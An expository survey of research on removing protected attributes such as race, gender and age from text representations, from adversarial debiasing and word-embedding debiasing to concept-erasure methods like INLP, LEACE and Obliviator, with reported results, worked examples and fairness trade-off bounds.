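Elazar and Goldberg had credit, insurance and hiring decisions in mind, but they found no suitable public data and used tweets instead. For one task, they removed the emojis from tweets and trained a model to predict whether the emojis had been happy or sad. For the other, they removed the names of any users mentioned and trained a model to predict whether the tweet had mentioned someone.

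The race labels come from DIAL, a collection of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built it to study African-American English in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They matched each tweet's coordinates to a small census area, usually of 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the racial makeup of the areas each user tweeted from. They used these averages to fit a statistical model that gives each of four demographic groups its own word frequencies. A tweet from a mostly Black neighborhood counts as African-American English only if its words fit the model's frequencies for African-American English. In the model, for example, "iont" (for "I don't") is 931 times as frequent in that group's vocabulary as in the rest.

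Blodgett and colleagues call the neighborhood figures a "rough proxy" and note that not all African Americans speak the dialect and not all its speakers are African American. The "race" label in these experiments therefore marks dialect, and it was inferred partly from the same words the encoder takes as input. Elazar and Goldberg also kept only tweets whose labels the model had assigned with over 80% confidence. They acknowledge that this makes DIAL an extreme case, in which the attribute is unusually easy to predict from the language.

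Labels for gender and age (18 to 34, or 35 and over) come from PAN16, a data set of 436 Twitter users with up to 1,000 tweets each. Its annotators labelled the users by looking them up on LinkedIn. Elazar and Goldberg balanced all the data so that random guessing would be 50% accurate for every label and attribute.

### The attacker's results

The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a running summary of 300 numbers. The final summary was the representation. The adversary was a network with one hidden layer, trained through gradient reversal. The attacker had the same architecture and trained on the same tweets.

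| Task and attribute | Attribute predicted directly from the text | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

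Without an adversary, the encoder still learned the author's attribute, even though the data was balanced so that the attribute didn't help predict the label. Adversarial training removed more than half of this leakage for sentiment and race, but only about a sixth of it for gender.

The adversary's accuracy did not indicate that the attribute could still be recovered. When the task was sentiment and the attribute was race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, while the attacker's was 56.0%. Elazar and Goldberg repeated this attack with 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, and the attacker's accuracy rose to 59.7%.

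They also attacked DeepMoji, a published encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. They predicted race from its representations with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age with 67.1%. A network trained on the text to predict these attributes was about as accurate.

### Why a defeated adversary is weak evidence

The adversary and the attacker had the same design and data, so the gap is most likely because the adversary has to learn from an encoder that keeps changing, while the attacker trains on a fixed one.

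Suppose an encoder outputs a single number, +1 for authors from group A and −1 for authors from group B. The adversary learns that positive means A. Gradient reversal then pushes the encoder to swap the signs, so the adversary misclassifies everyone until it learns the new rule. Then the encoder swaps the signs again. The adversary's accuracy averages about 50% over training, but after each swap the number still identifies the group perfectly. An attacker trained on the frozen encoder's output only has to learn the current rule to recover the group.

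Something similar happens in real networks. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) tried penalizing their encoder whenever the adversary gave a high probability to the correct one of two groups. The encoder learned to make the adversary predict the opposite group, so reversing the adversary's predictions would still reveal the correct one. Plain gradient reversal has the same weakness because it rewards the encoder for increasing the adversary's loss. That loss is about 0.69 when the adversary gives the correct group a probability of 0.5, and 2.3 when it gives it 0.1, so the encoder gains more by making the adversary confidently wrong than by making it unsure.

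Elazar and Goldberg conclude that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and that researchers need a separately trained attacker, preferably tested on unseen data. The advice still applies, because *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) describes the same gap between adversary and attacker in models that work with data other than text.

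### Attempts to strengthen the adversary

Elazar and Goldberg tried to close the gap in several ways. Enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 helped with gender and age, at different sizes, but no larger adversary did better than the original on sentiment and race. Raising λ, the weight of the adversarial term, also had mixed effects. On sentiment and race, λ = 3 increased the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 60.2%, and at λ = 5 the model no longer learned the task.

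An ensemble, in which several adversaries with different random starting weights attack the same encoder, worked better. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on sentiment and race to 54.8%, although two had raised it to 57.4%. With five, the model made no progress on the task for the first five passes through the data, and with ten it never learned the task. Combining larger networks, higher weights and ensembles brought no further gain. Deeper adversaries, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), resetting the adversary at intervals and giving it a head start didn't help either. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports a similar outcome on chest X-rays. Only the strongest of three adversarial ensembles hid demographic information on the test data, and that ensemble had missed the target on the development data.

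The repairs did worse on unbalanced data, which are closer to most real applications. Elazar and Goldberg built a training set in which the two sentiments were equally common overall, but 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one dialect group and 80% of those with the other sentiment came from the other group. They kept the attacker's data balanced so that the attacker couldn't score well just by recognizing sentiment. The attacker's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with a single adversary. Every larger adversary and every other value of λ that could be trained left more leakage. With two adversaries, the attacker's accuracy was 70.8%. Only five adversaries did better than one, reducing it to 58.6%, but they also lowered the accuracy on sentiment from 76.8% to 71.5%.

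### Rare words and overfitting

To find the source of the leak, Elazar and Goldberg swapped parts between two encoders, one trained without an adversary and one trained against five. Each encoder consists of a table of word embeddings and an LSTM that reads them. An attacker recovered the attribute with 67.8% accuracy when the LSTM came from the encoder trained without an adversary and the embeddings came from the other, but with only 59.3% accuracy in the reverse combination. Most of the leak therefore came from how the LSTM combined words.

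The embeddings contributed too, possibly through rare words. The embedding of a word that appears only a few times in training gets few updates, so it may keep an association with one group. To check this, the researchers repeated the sentiment and race experiment ten times and looked for tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers classified correctly, such as "Naw im cool" and "Been doing Spanish homework for 2 hours." The words in these tweets were significantly rarer than those in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers did not test whether removing rare words would reduce the leakage.

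They ruled out overfitting more directly by training an attacker on 90% of the training tweets and testing it on the remaining 10%. If adversarial training had removed the attribute from the tweets it used and failed only on new ones, the attacker would have been at chance. It was right for 62.2% of the tweets with sentiment and race, and for 64.3% with mention and race.

Complete success would also have guaranteed less than Elazar and Goldberg thought. In an appendix, they argue that a guarded representation ensures both demographic parity and equalized odds on balanced data. Their argument holds only for demographic parity. Suppose two groups each contain 50 happy and 50 sad tweets. A classifier labels 40 happy and 10 sad tweets "happy" in the first group, and 30 happy and 20 sad tweets "happy" in the second. Each group gets 50 "happy" labels, so an attacker who sees only the labels learns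 nothing about the group. But the true-positive rate is 80% in the first group and 60% in the second, which violates equalized odds.

### The same problem in word embeddings

Researchers found a parallel problem in word embeddings, where the best-known debiasing method used geometry instead of an adversary. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used embeddings trained on Google News, in which each word is a unit vector of 300 numbers. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found the single direction g that best accounts for these differences. They defined a word's gender bias as how far its vector points along g.

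Their method has two steps. The first, called neutralizing, removes the component along g from every word that is not gendered by definition, and rescales the result to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

The second, called equalizing, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along g. Any neutralized word, such as "babysit", is then equally close to both.

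This worked well by the measures Bolukbasi and colleagues chose. They generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y" and had ten crowd workers rate each one. A majority of the workers called 19% of the analogies stereotyped before debiasing and 6% after. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies barely changed.

The paper also described a form of bias that the gender direction does not capture. "Receptionist" was among the occupations closest to "softball" as opposed to "football", although none of these words is gendered by definition. After debiasing, "receptionist" ranked lower and "infielder" ranked higher. The researchers called this promising but had no ground truth for measuring such indirect bias.

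Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender bias remained after debiasing. They mainly observed that removing one direction leaves most similarities between words almost unchanged. Suppose, in an invented example, that word vectors have three coordinates and the first is the gender direction. If "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), their similarity, the inner product, is 0.87. Neutralizing turns them into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), so neither word points toward "she" any longer, but their similarity is still 0.80.

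They tested Bolukbasi and colleagues' embeddings and GN-GloVe, a set trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users can then drop.

| Test | Gender direction removed: before, after | GN-GloVe: ordinary GloVe, debiased |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most biased words, sorted into two clusters without labels: match with original gender bias | 99.9%, 92.5% | 100%, 85.6% |
| Classifier trained on 1,000 biased words, tested on 4,000 others | 98.3%, 88.9% | 98.7%, 96.5% |
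| Correlation between a word's original bias and the share of male-biased words among its neighbors | 0.74, 0.69 | 0.77, 0.74 |

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that these methods mostly hide bias instead of removing it. They argue that the usual analogies are "party tricks" and that the real danger is a résumé classifier that learns to favor some implicitly gendered words and then favors others associated with the same gender. Their experiments show that the debiased embeddings still contain the information such a classifier would need, but they did not build one.

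Gonen and Goldberg's figures probably overstate how much of the remaining structure is gender bias. The most female-biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased included "rookie" and "training_camp". Such words would partly separate by topic even in embeddings with no gender bias. Gonen and Goldberg did not test the embeddings that Zhang and colleagues had debiased with an adversary, but they expected similar results.

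### Does the leaked signal generalize?

An attacker can exploit any regularity in its data, including accidental ones. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tested whether accidental regularities explained the leakage in the tweets. They repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the attackers on people whose tweets were not in the training data. After adversarial training, the attackers predicted gender correctly 53.7% of the time and age 53.5% of the time, still significantly better than chance.

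They then tested the same attackers on two more sets of tweets and on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts. After adversarial training, accuracy was between 48.3% and 52.6%, except for age in blogs, where it was 55.1%. The attackers did no better on encoders trained without an adversary, where accuracy was between 50.3% and 51.6%. In a separate test, 28 volunteers rated the writer's gender for ten tweets that the attackers had classified most confidently. Their ratings for men and women did not differ significantly.

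Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had relied on correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new data. This is a good reason to doubt that the original gender and age results generalize well to other texts. But an attacker's failure on blogs shows only that its own rule does not carry over, and a new attacker trained on blogs might find a different rule. The researchers also did not retest race, which had leaked most in the original experiments. The race attacker had succeeded on 166,000 new tweets, though from the same collection, and spellings such as "iont" are unlikely to be quirks of one sample. Barrett and colleagues themselves state that their results do not show whether adversarial training is a good debiasing method.

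### Adversaries forced to differ

Elazar and Goldberg's ensembles had a plausible flaw. Adversaries that differ only in their random starting weights may all learn to look for the same thing. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, therefore added a loss that penalizes adversaries for resembling each other:

L_diff = λ_diff · Σ ‖H_iᵀ H_j‖², summed over all pairs i ≠ j

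H_i contains the numbers that adversary i computes in its hidden layers for a batch of examples. The penalty is zero if every pair of adversaries has orthogonal features, so each adversary has to detect the attribute in a different way.

They tested this on sentiment prediction in the DIAL tweets, with training data skewed 80 to 20 as before and balanced test data. The model was a fixed DeepMoji encoder with two trainable layers on top. They then used one linear attacker to try to predict race from the last hidden layer, and another to try to predict it from the model's output. The figures are averages over ten runs.

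| | Sentiment accuracy | True-positive gap | True-negative gap | Race predicted from hidden layer | Race predicted from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three independent adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three adversaries forced to differ | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

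Forcing the adversaries to differ gave the smallest gaps between the dialect groups and made results steadier from run to run. Accuracy also rose, probably because the link between dialect and sentiment that the model had learned from the skewed data did not hold in the test data. Most of the improvement, however, came from having any adversary at all. Although the model's decisions became much fairer, race was almost as easy to recover from the hidden layer as it was without an adversary. Han, Baldwin and Cohn attribute this partly to the fixed encoder, and write that none of the methods they tested provides meaningful privacy.

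### Adversarial Scrubbing on BERT

By 2021 most text classifiers no longer used LSTMs trained from scratch but pretrained language models such as Google's BERT. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues adapted adversarial training to BERT by adding a small network, the scrubber, between the encoder and the classifier. The adversary sees only the scrubber's output. The encoder, scrubber and classifier train together to minimize

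L_Y − λ₁·H + λ₂·δ

L_Y is the loss on the label, H is the entropy of the adversary's prediction, and δ is roughly the probability the adversary gives the correct group. For two groups, entropy is highest when the adversary gives each a probability of 0.5. The entropy term therefore rewards the encoder for making the adversary unsure, whereas gradient reversal also rewards it for making the adversary confidently wrong. The δ term led the encoder to make the adversary predict the opposite group, so the researchers used that term only for a data set with three gender labels. They also proved that no information leaks if the adversary is optimal and training converges, but again, real training need not meet these conditions.

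Before scrubbing, an attacker predicted race from the fine-tuned BERT model 31.2 points above chance on the DIAL tweets, compared with 14.5 for Elazar and Goldberg's LSTM. Scrubbing reduced this leakage to 8.2 points and lowered sentiment accuracy from 76.4% to 72.9%. On the PAN16 tweets, gender leakage fell from 18.5 points to 0.8 and age leakage from 10.1 to 4.7, with almost no change in accuracy on the mention task.

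These figures apply only to the scrubber's output. The representations that BERT passed to the scrubber still revealed race clearly, so a developer who reused them for another task would carry that information into it. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a study of language models used for summarization, also found that adversarial training protected only the representation it targeted.

A year later, *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022), which shares a lead author with Adversarial Scrubbing, attacked the method again while proposing a replacement. It trained BERT on the DIAL tweets with mention detection as the task, which the original paper had not tried. Scrubbing helped only a little. The attacker's F1 score, an alternative to accuracy, was still 21.7 points above the baseline, compared with 28.7 without scrubbing.

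They also tested a model scrubbed of both age and gender. Attackers beat the baseline by only about 2 points when predicting either attribute alone, but by 9.1 points when predicting the combination, such as "older woman".

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi also measured how fair the models' decisions were. On the sentiment task, where scrubbing had removed most of the race leakage, the scrubbed model was less fair than ordinary fine-tuned BERT. The parity gap between the dialect groups rose from about 15 points to 21.5, and the typical gap in true-positive rates rose from 14 points to 21.

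## 2020 to 2026: erasing an attribute from finished representations

Adversarial training shapes the encoder while it learns a task. From 2020, many researchers left the encoder unchanged and edited its finished representations to remove whatever revealed the protected attribute, an approach known as concept erasure. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) gave two reasons for the change. Adversarial networks are hard to train, and they need a task to train on, so they don't suit pretrained word embeddings that developers will reuse for many tasks. Elazar and his coauthors Goldberg and Gonen had shown in earlier papers that gender information remains after adversarial training and after the removal of a single gender direction.

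### Iterative nullspace projection

Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats two steps. The first trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute. The classifier has a weight vector w, and its score for a representation h is w·h, plus a constant. The second step removes from every representation its component along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Now w·h′ = 0 for everyone, so the classifier gives everyone the same score. The vectors h for which w·h = 0 form the classifier's nullspace, which gives the method its name.

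In an invented example, a representation has two numbers. The average is (2, 1) for group A and (−2, −1) for group B, and the classifier has learned the weights w = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. Its score for A's average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2w = (1.2, 1.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6), and the same projection moves B's average to (−0.8, 0.6). The old classifier now gives both a score of 0. But the averages still differ, and a new classifier with weights (0.8, −0.6) gives them scores of +1 and −1. INLP therefore trains a new classifier on the projected data, projects again, and continues until no linear classifier beats chance. Each round removes one dimension when the attribute has two values. A second round here would put everyone at (0, 0) and destroy all other information. A BERT representation has 768 numbers, so it can go through more rounds before that happens.

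Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe word embeddings. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns from data which directions to remove, reduced accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions defined by word pairs such as "woman" and "man" reduced it only to 80.7%. However, a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the INLP embeddings with 85.0% accuracy. The clustering that Gonen and Goldberg had measured among neighboring words also largely remained, as the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbors fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

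"Null It Out" (2020) removes gender from representations in rounds, each of which trains a linear classifier to predict gender and then projects out the direction it uses. After 300 rounds on BERT representations of the biographies in Bias in Bios, accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the typical gap in true-positive rates between men and women fell from 18.4 points to 9.5. Each round trained the gender classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession, because gender can be predictable among nurses, for example, even when it is unpredictable across the whole data set.

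Erasure lowers accuracy more when the attribute and the label are correlated. On the dialect tweets, INLP lowered sentiment accuracy only from 76% to 75% when both dialect groups were equally common in each sentiment class. When the classes were skewed 80 to 20, it reduced the gap in true-positive rates between the dialect groups from 45 points to 15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

### Finding the one direction that matters

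INLP needs many rounds because a trained classifier's weights may not point from one group's average to the other's. In the example above, that direction is (2, 1), and removing it with a single projection would have moved both averages to (0, 0). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this shortcut, called Mean Projection, on word embeddings. Linear classifiers had about as much trouble predicting gender after one such projection as after 35 rounds of INLP, and the single projection changed the words' nearest neighbors less. INLP did score better on the Word Embedding Association Test, but most of its effects came after linear classifiers had already failed, so the researchers doubted that the extra rounds were removing subtler forms of bias.

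R-LACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), finds the direction with a minimax game like the one in adversarial debiasing, but a much simpler one. A linear predictor with weights θ tries to predict the attribute Z, and a projection matrix P tries to prevent it:

min over θ, max over P: Σ ℓ(Zᵢ, θ·Phᵢ)

Here ℓ is the predictor's loss on person i. The method has no encoder to train and no task. The algorithm takes several gradient steps on θ to lower the loss, then several on P to raise it, and repeats. A true projection either removes a direction completely or keeps it, so gradient steps can't move smoothly from one projection to another. R-LACE therefore lets P remove directions partially during training (the R stands for "relaxed") and rounds P to a true projection at the end. INLP removes the direction its current classifier uses, while R-LACE looks for the direction whose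 removal leaves the best linear predictor with the highest loss.

*LEACE* made the adversarial game unnecessary by giving a formula for erasing the attribute. The formula gives both groups the same average representation, which is the condition for linear guardedness.

A linear attacker can do no better than a constant guess if both groups have the same average representation. Suppose that half of group A have h = 2 and half have h = −2, and that the attacker uses h as its score for membership in A. Its logarithmic loss is 0.13 on the first half and 2.13 on the second, an average of 1.13. Giving everyone in A the group's average score of 0, a probability of 0.5, would reduce the loss to 0.69. For any convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. Because the score is linear, the average score is the score of the average representation. If the averages are the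 same in both groups, the attacker can therefore give everyone that one score without increasing its loss. If the averages differ, a small weight in the direction of the difference lowers the logarithmic loss below that of the best constant guess.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE chooses the one that moves the representations least, measured by the mean squared distance. For an attribute with two values, its formula simplifies to

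h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Everyone moves parallel to δ, by an amount that depends on how strongly their whole representation indicates one group. In the two-number example, δ = (4, 2) and μ = (0, 0) if the groups are equally large. If the variances are 6 and 2 and the covariance is 2, a person at (3, 0) moves to (1, −1), a distance of 2.2. Mean Projection would move the same person by 2.7, to (0.6, −1.2).

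On BERT representations of the biographies, LEACE reduced linear classifiers to chance accuracy with a small edit. R-LACE came close but took about a hundred times as long, and INLP did not reach chance with an edit of that size. In a test with 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's representations, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information. Removing less also makes it practical to erase an attribute at every layer of a language model. According to He and colleagues, a later variant, SPLINCE, gives the same protection against linear classifiers and also preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label.

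After LEACE, the accuracy of profession predictions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men's and women's true-positive rates fell from 19.8 points to 8.4. But refitting the profession classifier to the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% and the gap to 15.8 points. LEACE had equalized the average representations of men and women overall, but not, for example, those of male and female surgeons. The refitted classifier probably used some of these remaining differences.

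The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to calculate the averages. A developer estimates δ, μ and Σ from a sample, so the averages will be only approximately equal for new people, even those from the same population.

### What a nonlinear attacker can still see

The earlier example of squaring h showed that equal averages do not stop a nonlinear attacker, and this is also true when the groups overlap. Suppose h is a single number, normally distributed around 0 in two equally large groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 3 in group B. The averages are equal, so LEACE changes nothing. An attacker who guesses B whenever h is above 1.57 or below −1.57, and A otherwise, is right 74% of the time. This rule is nonlinear because it treats large positive and large negative values alike.

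Even a linear rule has some success here, since guessing B only when h is above 1.57 is right 62% of the time. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers convex losses. Accuracy doesn't correspond to a convex loss, because it counts a confident mistake the same as a narrow one. He et al. make a similar point about ranking, where a linear score can be informative even though the averages are equal. Linear guardedness therefore means that a method such as logistic regression learns nothing useful, but some cutoffs on a linear score may still work.

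Real representations have this kind of structure. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) linearly erased gender from GloVe and BERT representations, but nonlinear classifiers still recovered it with over 99% accuracy.

They tried to prevent this by expanding each representation with extra features, such as the squares and products of its numbers, and then erasing the attribute linearly from the expanded version. To do this they used a kernel, a function that calculates the inner product of two expanded representations without listing the features, of which there may be infinitely many. They played the R-LACE game in this larger space and trained a small network to translate the result back into ordinary representations.

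The protection worked against attackers that used the same kernel, but attackers with other kernels could still recover gender. In an invented example of how this can happen, h is −1 or +1 with equal probability in group A. In group B, h is 0 half the time, and otherwise −√2 or +√2 with equal probability. In both groups, h averages 0 and h² averages 1. An attacker that uses only a weighted sum of h and h² therefore does no better than a constant guess under any convex loss, but an attacker that checks whether h² equals 1 can always identify the group.

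Other methods dropped the fixed set of features:

- Iterative Gradient-Based Projection, from *Shielded Representations* (2023), is a version of INLP with neural networks as its classifiers. A neural network has no single weight vector to remove, so the method uses the network's gradient to move each representation toward a point where the network gives both groups a probability of 0.5.
- FaRM, the replacement for adversarial training that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi proposed in 2022, uses a measure of roughly how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors with limited error. It spreads out the members of each group so that they no longer resemble one another more than they resemble everyone else. KRaM is a later version that uses kernels.

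*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear attacker without destroying useful information, unless the process that produced the data is known in detail. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find it.

### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, went after statistical dependence itself instead of one family of attackers. Their method, Obliviator, minimizes the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Ordinary covariance detects only linear relationships. HSIC considers smooth functions of the representation and smooth functions of the attribute, and adds up the squared covariances between them. If the kernels are rich enough, as the common Gaussian kernel is, HSIC is zero only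 when the representation and the attribute are independent. For a sample of n people, the estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(KHLH)

K is a table of how similar each pair of people's representations are. L is the same kind of table for the attribute, for example with 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise. H subtracts the row and column averages. With two equally large groups and this choice of L, the formula gives a quarter of the difference between average similarity within groups and average similarity across groups.

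Suppose group A has two people, with h = −1 and h = +1, and group B has two people, both with h = 0. The covariance between h and the group is zero, so linear erasure misses the dependence between them. If exp(−(h − h′)²) measures similarity, the average is 0.75 within groups (counting each person's similarity to themselves) and 0.37 across groups. HSIC is therefore about 0.1, and this nonzero value shows the dependence.

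Obliviator alternates between two steps. First, it trains a small network to produce an edited representation e from h by minimizing

HSIC(e, Z) − τ₁·HSIC(e, h) − τ₂·HSIC(e, Y)

plus a similar term for the result of the previous round. The first term removes the attribute and the others preserve useful information. If the task label Y is unavailable, Obliviator leaves that term out. The second step looks for functions of e that have no covariance with the attribute but correlate strongly with the original representation and the label. These functions become the input to the next round. No adversary has to be trained, because the kernels do its work through a formula.

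Akbari and colleagues tested finished representations with ten attackers (three neural networks and seven support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel) and reported the result of the most accurate one. Using more than one kind mattered because, in one experiment with a simpler eraser, the neural networks did no better than chance while a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did as well as the support vector machine. The networks had failed at first because the representation was hard to train on, although it still contained the attribute.

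The comparison included INLP, Adversarial Scrubbing, FaRM and KRaM. The table shows how far above chance the attackers' accuracy remained after the best of these earlier methods. Chance is the accuracy of always guessing the larger group.

| Task and protected attribute | Fine-tuned BERT | Frozen BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Mention, race | 12 points | 12 points |
| Sentiment, race | 13 points | 9 points |
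| Profession, gender | 14 points | 8 points |

Obliviator reduced the attackers to about chance in every case. It had the task labels for fine-tuned BERT but not for frozen BERT. A larger neural network trained to predict gender from the biographies' representations after erasure couldn't fit even its training examples much better than chance, which suggests that the two groups' representations overlapped.

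On fine-tuned BERT representations, Obliviator with task labels took about five minutes to reduce gender-prediction accuracy from 99.4% to 63%, and another 93 minutes to reduce it to chance. It lost more useful information when the training data were skewed. On the dialect tweets, reducing race-prediction accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5% with balanced classes, but from 72.4% to 57.8% with classes skewed 80 to 20.

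The results for GPT-2 were much like those for BERT, although several older methods did worse. FaRM and KRaM destroyed nearly all information about the profession. Obliviator preserved more of this information in the newer Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B. When Obliviator could use the profession labels with DeepSeek, accuracy fell only mildly. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off depends on what a model has learned and is "not necessarily an inherent real-world link".

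This is only partly right for Bias in Bios. The share of women differs between professions, so even perfectly accurate predictions would violate demographic parity, as in the hiring example. Full independence from gender must therefore reduce accuracy in predicting professions, however good the language model is. A better model can reduce only the loss beyond this unavoidable loss.

### Reconstruction plus independence

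Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, kept HSIC for removing the attribute but changed how the method preserves everything else. They argue that HSIC measures preserved information poorly, because shrinking every number in a representation by the same factor loses no information but can bring HSIC close to zero.

Their method trains an encoder that turns the original representation h into an erased one, e, and a decoder that reconstructs h from e and the protected attribute Z. The loss is

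‖h − decoder(e, Z)‖² + λ·HSIC(e, Z)

averaged over the training data. Since the decoder receives the attribute separately, the encoder doesn't need to store it. The design resembles Edwards and Storkey's system from 2015, with HSIC in place of the adversary, and it needs no task labels.

Simai and colleagues prove what would follow if both parts of the loss reached their ideal. They assume that h is determined by the attribute Z and by U, which stands for everything else worth keeping, that no two combinations of U and Z give the same h, and that U and Z are independent. If the decoder reconstructs h perfectly and e is independent of Z, then

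I(h; e) = H(h | Z) = H(U)

The mutual information I(h; e) is how much knowing e reduces uncertainty about h. For any e computed from h and independent of Z, it equals H(h | Z) − H(h | e, Z). The second term is zero when h can be perfectly reconstructed from e and Z, so no other representation independent of Z can retain more information about h.

The theorem establishes less about security than the phrase "perfect nonlinear guardedness" may suggest, because it assumes that e and Z are independent, which directly implies that no attacker can predict Z from e. Its contribution is to show that erasure needn't lose anything else. Simai and colleagues state that they do not prove that training reaches either condition. They show that when reconstruction is imperfect, a small error means a small loss of U, if U can be recovered from h in a stable way.

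The assumption that the useful information is independent of the erased attribute fails for the biographies, because a person's profession is worth keeping and is related to gender. In a simulation, the researchers gradually made one of three useful quantities depend on the attribute. Attackers predicted the attribute no better than chance throughout. The method kept almost all of the two unrelated quantities, but it removed more of the third as its dependence on the attribute grew.

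On the biographies, they compared their method with Obliviator at similar levels of erasure. Always guessing "male" would be right 53.7% of the time. All figures in the table are approximate.

| Representation | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% without task labels, 61% with them |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
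| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| Llama | 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

Without erasure, the professions could be predicted with 80.5% accuracy from BERT, 84.8% from DeepSeek and 83.4% from Llama. The new method lost about 6 points on BERT and 9 on DeepSeek. Its small loss on Llama is less impressive, because gender could still be predicted there at about 9 points above chance. Obliviator lost about 15 points on DeepSeek at best, which is hard to call mild. But a competing team ran this comparison and reported only the best of five training runs for every method, so a typical run would probably do worse.

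The researchers also tried other kinds of attackers, which did little or no better than chance on the biographies and the sentiment task. On the mention task, where chance is about 50%, a neural network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine with 56.0%, and a method that copies the label of the most similar examples with 57.3%.

Finally, they tested for independence without training an attacker. They used a permutation test, which shuffles the race labels many times and checks whether HSIC is higher with the true labels than with almost all of the shuffled ones. They ran it on 20 separate samples of tweets for each task. For the original BERT representations, the test rejected independence every time. For the erased representations, it never rejected independence with 1,000 tweets per sample, but with 5,000 it did so in 13 of 20 samples on the mention task and 10 of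 20 on the sentiment task. If the representations were independent of race, the test would reject independence in about one sample out of 20.

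## 2019 to 2023: hiding the attribute does not by itself make decisions fair

If an eraser makes the representation h statistically independent of the protected attribute Z, any classifier that uses only h satisfies demographic parity, because its output is also independent of Z. Edwards and Storkey showed that imperfect erasure still bounds the parity gap, and *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) derives a tight version of that bound. But demographic parity limits accuracy when the groups' base rates differ, and people also care about other fairness criteria.

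### A minimum number of errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out a lower limit on that price. Let b₀ and b₁ be the two groups' base rates, and Err₀ and Err₁ the shares of each group that a classifier gets wrong. If the classifier satisfies demographic parity, then

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁|

The proof is short. If 30% of a group are qualified and the classifier accepts only 20%, it must have rejected at least 10% of the group wrongly. In general, a classifier that accepts a share r of a group with base rate b has an error rate of at least |r − b|. Under demographic parity, r is the same in both groups, so

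Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |r − b₀| + |r − b₁| ≥ |b₀ − b₁|

The last step holds because going from b₀ to b₁ by way of r can't be shorter than going there directly.

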